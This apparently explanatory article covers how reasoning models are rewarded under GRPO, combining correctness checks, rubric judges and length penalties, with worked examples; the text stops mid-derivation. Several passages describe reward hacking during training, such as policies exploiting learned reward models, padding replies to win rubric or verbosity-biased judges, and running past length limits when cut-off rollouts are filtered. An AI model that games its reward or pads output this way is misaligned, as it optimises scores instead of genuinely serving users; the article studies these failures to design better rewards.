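# Length penalties combined with correctness and rubric rewards in reasoning training

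## How reasoning models are rewarded for being right, thorough and brief

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives its reply. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever the better attempts contained. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Many developers now add credit from a judge, a language model that checks the response against a list of written criteria (a rubric), and subtract a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Rubric credit can encourage longer responses because the criteria are mostly things to include, while the penalty encourages shorter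 ones. The check on the final answer does not depend on the length of the text before it.

### One prompt, eight rollouts

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and one complete response sampled from it a rollout. The usual algorithm for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

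advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem, the policy generates eight rollouts, and three of them reach the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The algorithm then makes the three correct rollouts more probable and the other five less probable. Eight is a realistic group size. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used eight rollouts per prompt in one training stage, while DeepSeekMath sampled 64.

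Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct rollout contains two thousand tokens of unproductive reasoning before the decisive step, the update reinforces that reasoning along with the step.

Only reward differences within the group also matter. When all eight rollouts are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If a length penalty then takes 0.01 from the four longer rollouts, the mean becomes 0.995, the standard deviation 0.005, and the advantages +1 for the short rollouts and −1 for the long ones. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small penalty until it affects the update about as much as correctness did in the earlier group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, note that a variant of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO drops the division. With that variant,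 the same penalty would give advantages of only ±0.005.

### Credit for a correct answer

A rollout earns the correctness reward when an automatic check finds its final answer right. The best-known example is the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They had the policy put its answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, they ran the code against test cases. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

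A rule-based checker is harder to fool than a judge, but it also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, it may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" because the strings differ. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based maths checkers classed 14% of correct responses as wrong on average. Results also depend heavily on configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. In the group of eight above, rejecting one of the three correct rollouts changes its advantage from +1.29 to −0.58, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

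Some checks also cover less than their names suggest. In one training task for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA model, the policy had to summarize a document in a prescribed data format. The reward depended only on whether the output fitted the format, not on the content of the summary.

The correctness reward does not directly penalize length. A correct rollout earns 1 whether it uses 500 tokens or 20,000. The reward can still change how long a model thinks if longer thinking makes correct answers more or less frequent.

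### Credit for meeting a rubric

Plenty of questions have no answer that a program can look up, for instance how to treat a patient. For these, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed a reward that a judge computes from a rubric specific to the prompt. Each of the k criteria has a weight w, and the judge returns c = 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and c = 0 if it does not. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

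r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A rubric reward whose only criterion is "the final answer matches the reference" is the same as the correctness reward. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", meaning typical mistakes, 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This variant gave the strongest results overall, but it leaves the judge to decide how to weigh the criteria.

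One question in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. A simple rubric for this question could have two criteria. The first is a presence criterion, which a response satisfies by stating something. Here, it must recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and the criterion has a weight of 1.0. The second is an avoidance criterion with a weight of 0.9, which a response satisfies by not endorsing the full 780 in that time.

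HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses another common scoring method, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how the grader adds up the points for all criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive points only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. In the dose example, the right dose would be worth +10 points and endorsing the full dose would be worth −9.

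| Reply | Weighted share of criteria met | HealthBench rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recommends about 150, then endorses 780 as an alternative | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Never mentions a dose | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Recommends 780 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first rule gives a reply that avoids the subject almost half the credit, because such a reply makes no mistakes. The second rule gives that reply zero, but clipping also gives zero to the reply with the dangerous dose, so both get the same group-relative advantage. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decision support, used the second kind of formula as its training reward and gave a score of zero to responses with empty reasoning or an empty answer.

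Most rubric criteria appear to reward a response for saying more. In the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues, pitfalls make up only 13.1% of roughly 155,000 criteria, and even that figure probably overstates the share of criteria that reward leaving something out. The prompt for generating the rubrics required every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the first wording describes an omission. In the actual bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, which a response can avoid by adding a sentence. The prompt includes conciseness only as an optional criterion for cases where brevity matters, and optional criteria have the lowest weight.

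The judge's errors tend in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi report that rubric judges err mostly by granting criteria that a response hasn't met, with one weak judge wrongly granting 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly refusing 4.4%. Such errors can leave the rubric unable to distinguish between rollouts. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), at one point in training, all eight responses earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups, and a stricter regrading of such training responses cut the score from 0.83 to 0.42. When all eight responses get full marks, only the other reward terms can differ, so a small length penalty has the same effect as in the all-correct maths group.

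### Which tokens each reward reads

A reasoning model's output consists of thinking tokens, the reasoning it writes before its reply, and answer tokens, the reply the user reads. DeepSeek-R1's training template marked the boundary with tags, and its developers added a format reward for using them correctly, weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer. The distinction matters because the rewards are not all computed from the same text.

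The answer checker evaluates only the final answer, and many judges see only the reply. Guo and colleagues, for example, scored helpfulness on the final summary alone to interfere less with the underlying reasoning, although they scored harmlessness on the whole response. Other developers give the judge the reasoning too, so it can reward thinking tokens directly. *AutoRubric* (2025), which trains models that reason about images, uses a rubric of checkpoints that should appear in sound reasoning. The reward is the fraction of those checkpoints that the judge finds in the model's reasoning.

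Length terms, meaning any part of the reward that depends on the number of tokens, vary more. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that both the reasoning and the final answers of a small model for fast conversation grew considerably during reinforcement learning, and that penalties on reasoning length and answer length controlled this growth. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes one training run that penalized only reasoning tokens past a threshold and another that penalized very long responses only when they scored no better than their group's average. Length penalties can therefore create quite different incentives, and a report that a model's responses became shorter or longer is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the term counted.

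A judge that reads only the reply still affects the thinking, because its score enters the advantage, which applies to every token of the rollout. Training therefore also makes whatever amount of thinking happened to precede the well-rated replies more likely. If the length penalty counts both thinking and reply tokens, the policy can also offset a longer reply by thinking less.

### Why charge for length at all

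The most obvious reason to reward brevity is that longer responses take more computation and time. A language model generates tokens one after another, so each one adds to the user's wait. Training also takes a lot of computation. Each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens at most. Guo and colleagues still saw the finished R1 overthink simple questions, using extra computation for little benefit.

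Training systems also impose a maximum length and stop any rollout that reaches it, which can leave good reasoning without an answer to check. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for safety, gives truncated rollouts a flat −0.5 on the grounds that they are too incomplete for a judge to grade. Developers can reduce cut-offs by teaching the policy to finish sooner or by raising the limit. Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the training of R1-Zero, and both performance and response length jumped, so at least some of the extra length was useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* instead encouraged shorter output in the stage that trains on human preferences, by setting a limit of about 12,000 tokens and keeping the cut-off rollouts in the update. The paper credits that stage with better responses because it penalized verbose and repetitive text. Readability is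 therefore a fair reason for a length term even when token costs are low.

The judge may also favor longer responses for reasons other than the rubric's contents. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists verbosity bias as a known fault of language-model judges, which may score a response higher simply because it is longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same bias in reward models trained on human preferences, and policies learn to exploit it. When DeepSeek's team built the preference data for R1's helpfulness reward, they kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths so that the reward model would not learn to equate length with quality.

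### Three possible outcomes

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports three training runs in which response length differed widely. Under plain GRPO, the average response shrank almost to nothing, because terse answers without reasoning earned the outcome reward. With the rubric-based reward but no length penalty, responses grew without limit. With both, length stayed within a narrow band. The first result is surprising because R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily under a reward for correct answers and proper format. A likely explanation is that extra thinking earns more reward in competition maths but did not in the audio tasks, or not enough. The contrast with R1-Zero shows that a correctness reward alone has no fixed effect on length. The stable length in the third run is not yet evidence that it was the right length.

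When a policy trains on all three rewards together, it may learn shortened reasoning, which saves compute if accuracy holds but is harmful if accuracy falls, especially on hard problems. It may also learn padding, which is text that raises the reward without improving the response. An evaluator can detect padding only with a measure of quality that the training judge did not supply. Or the policy may settle at the combined optimum, the length at which the total reward is highest. Showing this requires establishing how the reward changes with length and checking that both shorter and longer responses would have earned less, because a flat length curve alone is not enough evidence.

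The length that maximizes the combined reward is not necessarily the best length for the user. If the judge gives too much credit for detail, the reward may peak at a padded answer, and if the length penalty is too steep, it may peak at reasoning too short to solve the problem. A policy can also shorten its reasoning and pad its answer in the same run, with little change in the total token count.

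## Three ways to put length into the reward

The optimum of the combined reward depends on the formula that turns tokens into reward, and developers use three broad kinds. An overlong penalty applies only to tokens beyond a threshold. A length-scaled correctness reward gives a correct answer less reward the more tokens it uses. A token budget sets a length in advance, either as a hard limit on every rollout or as a target in the prompt.

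To compare the three ways, suppose a policy attempts one maths problem four times. It answers correctly in 6,000 and 18,000 tokens and incorrectly in 2,000 and 14,000.

### Overlong penalties

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced a widely copied overlong penalty as part of a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They allowed at most 20,480 tokens per rollout and used the last 4,096 of them as a ramp. For a rollout of L tokens, the penalty is:

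- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480

A rollout of 16,000 tokens receives no penalty. One of 18,432 tokens is halfway up the ramp and receives a penalty of 0.5, and one that reaches the maximum receives the full penalty of 1. Since generation stops at 20,480 tokens, the last line effectively covers rollouts that were cut off.

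DAPO adds this penalty to a correctness reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A cut-off rollout has no final answer to check, so it counts as wrong and earns −2 in total. The right answer in 18,000 tokens earns 0.61, while the one in 6,000 tokens earns the full 1, as would any right answer of up to 16,384 tokens. Below that threshold, the reward gives the policy no incentive to write shorter answers.

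The effect of the length penalty depends on the scale of the correctness reward. In DAPO, a right answer that ends on the last allowed token still scores 0, while a short wrong answer scores −1. If a developer copies the penalty but scores wrong answers as 0, the two outcomes tie.

The penalty is easy to copy, needing only a few lines of configuration in the open-source training library verl. The reward-shaping function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions* supports only this kind of penalty. The *DAPO* page in the manual for Swift, another training library, describes the same three-part function and a switch for a second technique, overlong filtering.

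### Leaving cut-off rollouts out of the update

Overlong filtering removes cut-off rollouts from the loss, so their tokens become neither more nor less probable. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing sound reasoning just for reaching the length limit, which could give the policy a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

In their step-by-step results, the score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36 when filtering was added, and later from 38 to 41 when the soft penalty was added. However, verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents the open-source implementation, reports that most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the penalty.

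In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze replies that the two techniques don't overlap at all. A penalty gives the policy an incentive to finish sooner, but filtering doesn't, because a rollout excluded from the loss doesn't affect the policy. Users will therefore still get overlong responses after deployment.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might have four right answers, two wrong answers and two rollouts that hit the limit, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no ramp. If the cut-off rollouts count as wrong, they and the wrong answers both get an advantage of −1. If the trainer drops them before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, right answers get +0.71, wrong answers −1.41 and cut-off rollouts 0, which creates an incentive to run past the limit on problems the policy would get wrong anyway. DAPO's version keeps the cut-off rollouts in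 the mean and drops them only from the loss, which gives +1, −1 and 0. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, and kalomaze adds that the baseline for the remaining rollouts still includes the ones dropped from the loss.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests both versions directly, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the trainer dropped cut-off rollouts before computing the mean, accuracy rose among the rollouts that finished. But the share of rollouts that hit the limit rose steadily, and overall training accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. Dropping cut-off rollouts only from the loss gave results between these and those of training without filtering. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all the variants were equally accurate, but the model trained without filtering used fewer tokens, so the Skywork team did not use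 filtering.

Other teams have had mixed results:

- *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports no benefit from filtering and a higher share of overlong rollouts, many of them repetitive. The team kept the negative reward for them.
- In *VL Norm* (2025), an experiment on arithmetic puzzles, filtering produced the longest responses and DAPO's soft penalty the shortest. Neither helped performance, and the paper suggests that the penalty restricted exploration.
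- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering at each stage of a schedule with rising limits. Filtering gave better results in the earlier stages, but in the last one, at 32,000 tokens, the model trained without it did better and wrote more concisely.
- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning tricks, found substantial benefits at a limit of 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Filtering also reduced the share of outputs that repeated themselves without ending, the opposite of what kalomaze's argument predicts.

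Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the cut-off rollouts contain. A tight limit cuts off a lot of productive reasoning, and punishing it adds noise. With a generous limit, most cut-off rollouts are repetition, which the policy should learn to avoid. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the Skywork experiment and *Part I* used similar limits on different models and length moved in opposite directions. Still, filtering removes a direct incentive to finish, and a developer who uses it without a ramp relies on another part of training to supply one.

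*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tries a compromise for coding models. It exempts only a set proportion of the cut-off rollouts whose answers aren't wrong and whose last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them. Training was more stable than with full filtering or none. But length grew about as fast with 30% of these rollouts exempt as with all of them exempt, so even a partial exemption seems to remove most of the restraint on length.

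### Length-scaled correctness rewards

An overlong penalty treats 2,000 and 16,000 tokens alike. Developers who want shorter reasoning on ordinary problems need a reward that varies over the whole range. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the simplest form:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The constant γ (gamma) is the penalty per token. At γ = 0.00002, the right answer in 6,000 tokens earns 0.88 and the one in 18,000 earns 0.64. A right answer earns less than a wrong one only if it exceeds 50,000 tokens.

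Peng and colleagues point out that a single per-token penalty rarely suits every problem. If a hard problem needs 15,000 tokens, a right answer loses 0.30 for tokens it needed. If an easy problem needs 500 tokens and the policy uses 1,000, the waste lowers the reward by only 0.01. A higher γ would discourage the waste but increase the penalty on the hard problem.

The group-normalized forms therefore compare each rollout with others for the same prompt. The Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi k1.5 model with a length reward based on the shortest and longest rollouts in the group:

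λ = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so it is penalized for being in the longer half of the range but not rewarded for being short. Moonshot multiplied the result by a weight and added it to the correctness reward. Because the penalty could slow early training, Moonshot first trained without it and then switched it on. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) includes this normalization among its standard baselines for length control, along with DAPO's ramp and a hard limit.

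Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use only the right answers as the yardstick:

reward = 1 − α · σ((L − mean) / standard deviation) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Here the mean and standard deviation are for the lengths of the right answers to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the strength of the length penalty and must be below 1. A right answer of any length earns at least 1 − α, which is always more than a wrong answer earns.

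The adaptive length penalty of Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, changes the price instead of the yardstick. It estimates how easy a prompt is from the share of rollouts that solve it:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − β · L · max(solve rate, 1/K)

K is the number of rollouts, and β (beta) is the penalty per token on a prompt that the policy always solves. If only half the rollouts succeed, the penalty per token is half as large. The floor of 1/K keeps a small penalty on prompts that no rollout solves. Xiang and colleagues write N where L appears here and call it a normalization constant, but the term can favor shorter rollouts only if N depends on each rollout's length.

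The table gives the total reward for the four rollouts, using a weight of 1 for the Kimi k1.5 term, α = 0.2 for Arora and Zanette, and 0.00002 for both γ and β.

| Reward | Right, 6,000 tokens | Right, 18,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 14,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's overlong penalty | 1.00 | 0.61 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Linear | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
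| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive length penalty | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

All five formulas give the shorter right answer a higher reward than the longer one, and rank both above the two wrong answers. The gap between the right answers varies across formulas for reasons that have little to do with how many tokens the shorter one saves. With exactly two right answers, the Arora–Zanette reward gives 0.95 and 0.85 whether their lengths differ by 12 tokens or 12,000. The Kimi k1.5 term likewise always differs by a full point between the shortest and longest rollouts if both are right. Only the linear reward and the adaptive penalty scale in proportion to the number of tokens.

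GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean, so a correct answer can end up with a negative advantage. If all four rollouts were correct, the longest one's reward would fall below the mean under any of the length-scaled rewards, and the update would make that rollout less likely. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes a method, DRPO, that avoids this by weighting correct answers only against each other, which keeps their learning signal positive at any length.

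Xiang and colleagues trained with a β of 0.0000001, far lower than the one in the table. If N is a rollout's length in tokens, the penalty at that β is no more than 0.0016 even for a rollout of 16,384 tokens. A penalty that small hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers, but when every rollout is right, GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation. Some of the method's adaptiveness may therefore come from GRPO's normalization and not from the solve rate.

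Their comparison is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. The model trained with the adaptive penalty used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest problems as on the easiest, up from 2.41 times before training. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, which has no term for difficulty. Xiang and colleagues used the other models as published, so the training data and number of steps also differed.

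### Should a wrong answer pay for its length?

Long wrong answers waste as much compute as long right ones, which is a reason to penalize their length too. But if every rollout on a hard prompt fails and the reward still penalizes length, the shortest one scores highest. The adaptive penalty has a lower weight on such prompts, but standard GRPO cancels that reduction when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because the weight is the same for every rollout in the group. The policy then learns to stop reasoning early on problems where more thinking might have helped.

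The linear and Arora–Zanette rewards avoid this by giving every wrong answer the same score. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL penalizes length only in right answers, or suspends the penalty altogether when accuracy drops. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that restricting the penalty to right answers can make training more stable, but treats the reason as an open question. The cosine reward departs furthest from a flat length penalty, since it penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones.

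Peng and colleagues combine the two ideas by comparing lengths only among right answers and then multiplying the resulting length advantage by the solve rate. Because they multiply after the group comparison, the scaling still has an effect when every right answer in the group is scaled by the same rate. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses an adaptive penalty, one whose strength changes during training.

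### Token budgets

The crudest budget is a hard limit, with zero reward for any rollout that reaches it unfinished. It requires a lower maximum length but no new formula. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the rollout that reaches the right answer in 6,000 earns 1 and the other three earn 0. The policy would have solved the problem in 18,000 tokens, but that attempt earns the same reward as any other failure.

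A limit can improve the reward in two ways, as the Skywork report shows by splitting training accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = share of rollouts that finish × accuracy of those that finish

At the start of Skywork's first training stage, about 40% of rollouts hit the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps because more rollouts finished, but accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply and began to improve only later. Under a tight limit, then, reward can rise for a while even as the policy gets worse at solving problems.

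The limit also affects some problems more than others. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that before training, more than 75% of a small model's responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, an easier benchmark. ThinkPrune tightened the limit in steps, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, while Skywork raised its limit once performance levelled off. NVIDIA's DLER recipe also uses truncation as its length penalty.

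A budget in the prompt leaves the choice to the user. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, appended an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the target drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their exact version charges for any departure from the target:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − L|

A rollout that misses the target length by 3,333 tokens incurs a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. Aggarwal and Welleck trained with a maximum of about 4,000 tokens, so larger misses were rare but possible. For example, if the target is 100 tokens and the policy answers correctly in 4,000, the reward is −0.17, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong answer of the target length.

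The exact version is also the only one of these rewards that directly encourages padding. With a target of 8,000 tokens, a right answer in 6,000 gets 0.40, and adding any 2,000 tokens would raise that to 1 if the answer stayed right. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model toward the target even when fewer tokens would do. A right answer in 18,000 tokens gets −2.0, below the −1.8 that both wrong answers get. A developer who keeps the same coefficient with much longer rollouts would therefore be training mostly for length.

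The maximum version removes the reward for filling space:

reward = 0.0003 × (target − L) + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1, if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

This uses the coefficient from the exact version because Aggarwal and Welleck state it only for that formula. A correct answer of exactly the target length earns 0.5. The reward rises as the answer gets shorter, reaching its maximum of 1 at 1,667 tokens under the target, and falls to 0 at 1,667 tokens over. With a target of 8,000, the correct 6,000-token answer earns 1 and the other three rollouts earn 0, just as under the hard limit. Unlike the hard limit, this reward changes gradually around the target, so the policy can learn from small overruns and small savings. If the target is below 1,667 tokens, no answer can earn the full reward, so the policy always has an incentive to shorten its answers.

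Aggarwal and Welleck trained a small model for 700 steps on the exact version, then for 120 on the maximum version. The exact model's average length was within about 3% of the requested length on maths problems but off by 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the exact model used 1.01 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, and the maximum model used 1.36 times as many. The original model, before either stage of training, used 2.41 times as many, so learning to obey a stated length appears to have made the model less able to match the amount of thinking to what a problem needs.

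Two larger projects adopted the scheme with fewer possible targets. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the exact form with a small set of targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps on the exact form, to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning, and then about 100 on the maximum form, to shorten that reasoning where possible. Its targets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

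### Where the charges fall

| Reward | Where the charge begins | Do wrong answers pay for length? | Does a shorter right answer earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's overlong penalty | At 16,384 tokens | Yes, beyond the threshold | Only beyond the threshold |
| Linear | At the first token | No | Yes, equally for each token saved |
| Kimi k1.5 | Halfway between the shortest and longest rollouts | Yes, in the longer half | Yes, relative to the group |
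| Arora and Zanette | At the first token, most steeply near the average right answer | No | Yes, relative to the other right answers |
| Adaptive length penalty | At the first token, at a higher price on easy prompts | Yes | Yes, most on easy prompts |
| Hard limit | All at once, at the limit | No, they earn zero anyway | No, if both fit |
| L1, exact | At any departure from the target | Yes, for being too short as well | Only above the target; below it, it earns less |
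| L1, maximum | 1,667 tokens below the target | No | Yes, down to that point |

These differences matter more when the reward includes a rubric score. Under an overlong penalty or a hard limit, a reply can grow by thousands of tokens before its length reduces the reward, so added text increases the total reward even if it raises the rubric score only slightly. Rewards that penalize length from the first token at least subtract something for each added sentence.

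Most of the length-scaled designs, however, require each reply to be clearly right or wrong, and a rubric often gives a score in between. In the earlier medical example, the reply that recommended the correct dose and then endorsed a dangerous one scored 0.53. A developer could pick a score above which a reply counts as right, apply the same length penalty to every reply whatever its score, or multiply the rubric score by a length factor such as 1 − γL. With multiplication, each extra token would lower that reply's reward by only about half as much as it would lower a perfect reply's, so the length penalty would be weakest for the worst replies.

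## What the combined reward favours in theory

A policy that maximizes the combined reward keeps writing as long as the next stretch of text earns more than it costs. Suppose that, for some type of prompt, a response of L thousand tokens is right with probability p(L) and earns an average rubric score of g(L). If the developer gives the rubric a weight of β and charges λ (lambda) for every thousand tokens, the expected reward is:

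R(L) = p(L) + βg(L) − λL

Let p′(L) and g′(L) be the gains in accuracy and rubric score per extra thousand tokens at length L. If both gains shrink as the response grows, the reward peaks where they balance the charge:

p′(L) + βg′(L) = λ

As long as the rubric score still rises with length, adding a rubric always makes the best response longer.

### A worked example

The following curves are an illustration and do not come from any real model:

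- p(L) = 0.8(1 − e^(−L/2))
- g(L) = 0.8(1 − e^(−L/8))

Accuracy levels off after a few thousand tokens, while the rubric score climbs slowly. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.02, the best length without the rubric satisfies 0.4e^(−L/2) = 0.02, which gives L = 2 ln 20, or about 6.0. With the rubric, the condition becomes 0.4e^(−L/2) + 0.05e^(−L/8) = 0.02, and the best length rises to about 9.2.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Rubric score | Combined reward |
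|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 9,200 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 12,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 18,000 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Adding the rubric reward makes the optimal response about 50% longer, an increase of 3,200 tokens. Accuracy rises only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the rubric score rises from 0.42 to 0.55. The formula doesn't determine whether the higher rubric score reflects a better response or the extra tokens are padding.

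The peak is also broad. A policy that writes 12,000 tokens earns only about 0.01 less than the maximum, so training could settle thousands of tokens from the optimum with little loss of reward.

The example treats the response as one block of text. Suppose instead that accuracy depends only on the thinking tokens and that the judge reads only the reply. The two lengths can then be optimized separately. With the same numbers, the policy does best with 6,000 tokens of thinking and a 7,300-token reply, so the rubric doesn't shorten the thinking. But with a hard limit of 8,000 tokens in total and no other length penalty, the best split is about 4,900 tokens of thinking and 3,100 of reply, with an accuracy of 0.73. Without a rubric, the policy could spend nearly all 8,000 tokens on thinking and reach an accuracy of almost 0.79. Under a tight limit, a policy can therefore maximize its reward by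 shortening its reasoning and lengthening its reply.

### When the best length is an extreme

If λ exceeds the combined gain from the first tokens, the best response is empty. In the example, this happens when λ is above 0.45 per thousand tokens. If the rollout limit is 16,000 tokens and λ is below about 0.007, the reward is still rising at the limit, so the best policy uses all 16,000 tokens. An overlong penalty has a similar effect, because λ is zero below its threshold. Above the threshold, DAPO's ramp subtracts 0.24 per thousand tokens, far more than either curve still gains, so the best length is the threshold.

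The assumption that extra tokens bring shrinking gains can also fail on a hard problem. Suppose no attempt succeeds in under 10,000 tokens, and 15% succeed at that length. At λ = 0.02, an attempt of that length incurs a length penalty of 0.20 but earns a correctness reward of only 0.15 on average, so the policy gets a higher expected reward by giving up immediately.

### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the price

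GRPO does not use R(L) directly. When rollouts differ only in length, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small penalty, as in the earlier group of eight right answers. In fact λ cancels out, because the standard deviation of the rewards is proportional to it:

advantage = (mean length − L) / standard deviation of the lengths

Arora and Zanette consider a group of correct answers whose rewards are spread evenly over the range their penalty allows. The shortest answer then has an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), however strong the penalty is. When they trained with advantages divided by the standard deviation, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left the division out of their method. *Learning When to Think* (2026) identifies the same problem in a reward that shrinks by a fixed factor with each reasoning token, and it also only subtracts the mean.

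Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within a group preserves the ranking of its rollouts but gives all-correct groups more weight relative to mixed ones, which can distort the policy's choices considerably. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are right, and the policy could finish the eighth either at the average length or one standard deviation shorter, with some added risk of getting it wrong. A right answer of average length has an advantage of about 0, a shorter right answer about +1, and a wrong answer −2.65. The shorter attempt therefore has the higher expected advantage if the added risk of failure is below 27%, however small λ is. Without the division, if the standard deviation of length is 1,000 tokens and λ is 0.02, the shorter attempt has the higher expected reward only if the added risk is below about 2%.

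The division also magnifies the judge's errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus noise, and argues that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved quality and diversity in training with a learned reward model, but made little difference where rewards were sparse and noise-free. Rubric scores are probably noisy too, since judges often credit criteria that a response hasn't met.

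### Two faults of a coupled reward

Peng and colleagues blame the accuracy lost under length penalties on two faults of coupled rewards, which combine correctness and length before comparing rollouts. They call the first one dilution of the length baseline. Under their linear reward, where a right answer earns 1 − γL and a wrong one 0, let ρ be the share of rollouts that are right. Subtracting the group's mean gives a right answer the following advantage:

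advantage = (1 − ρ) − γ(L − ρ × mean length of the right answers)

If two of eight rollouts are correct, at 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, the reference length is 2,500 tokens instead of their average of 10,000, so both count as far too long.

Rearranging the formula shows what this does:

advantage = (1 − ρ)(1 − γ × mean length) − γ(L − mean length)

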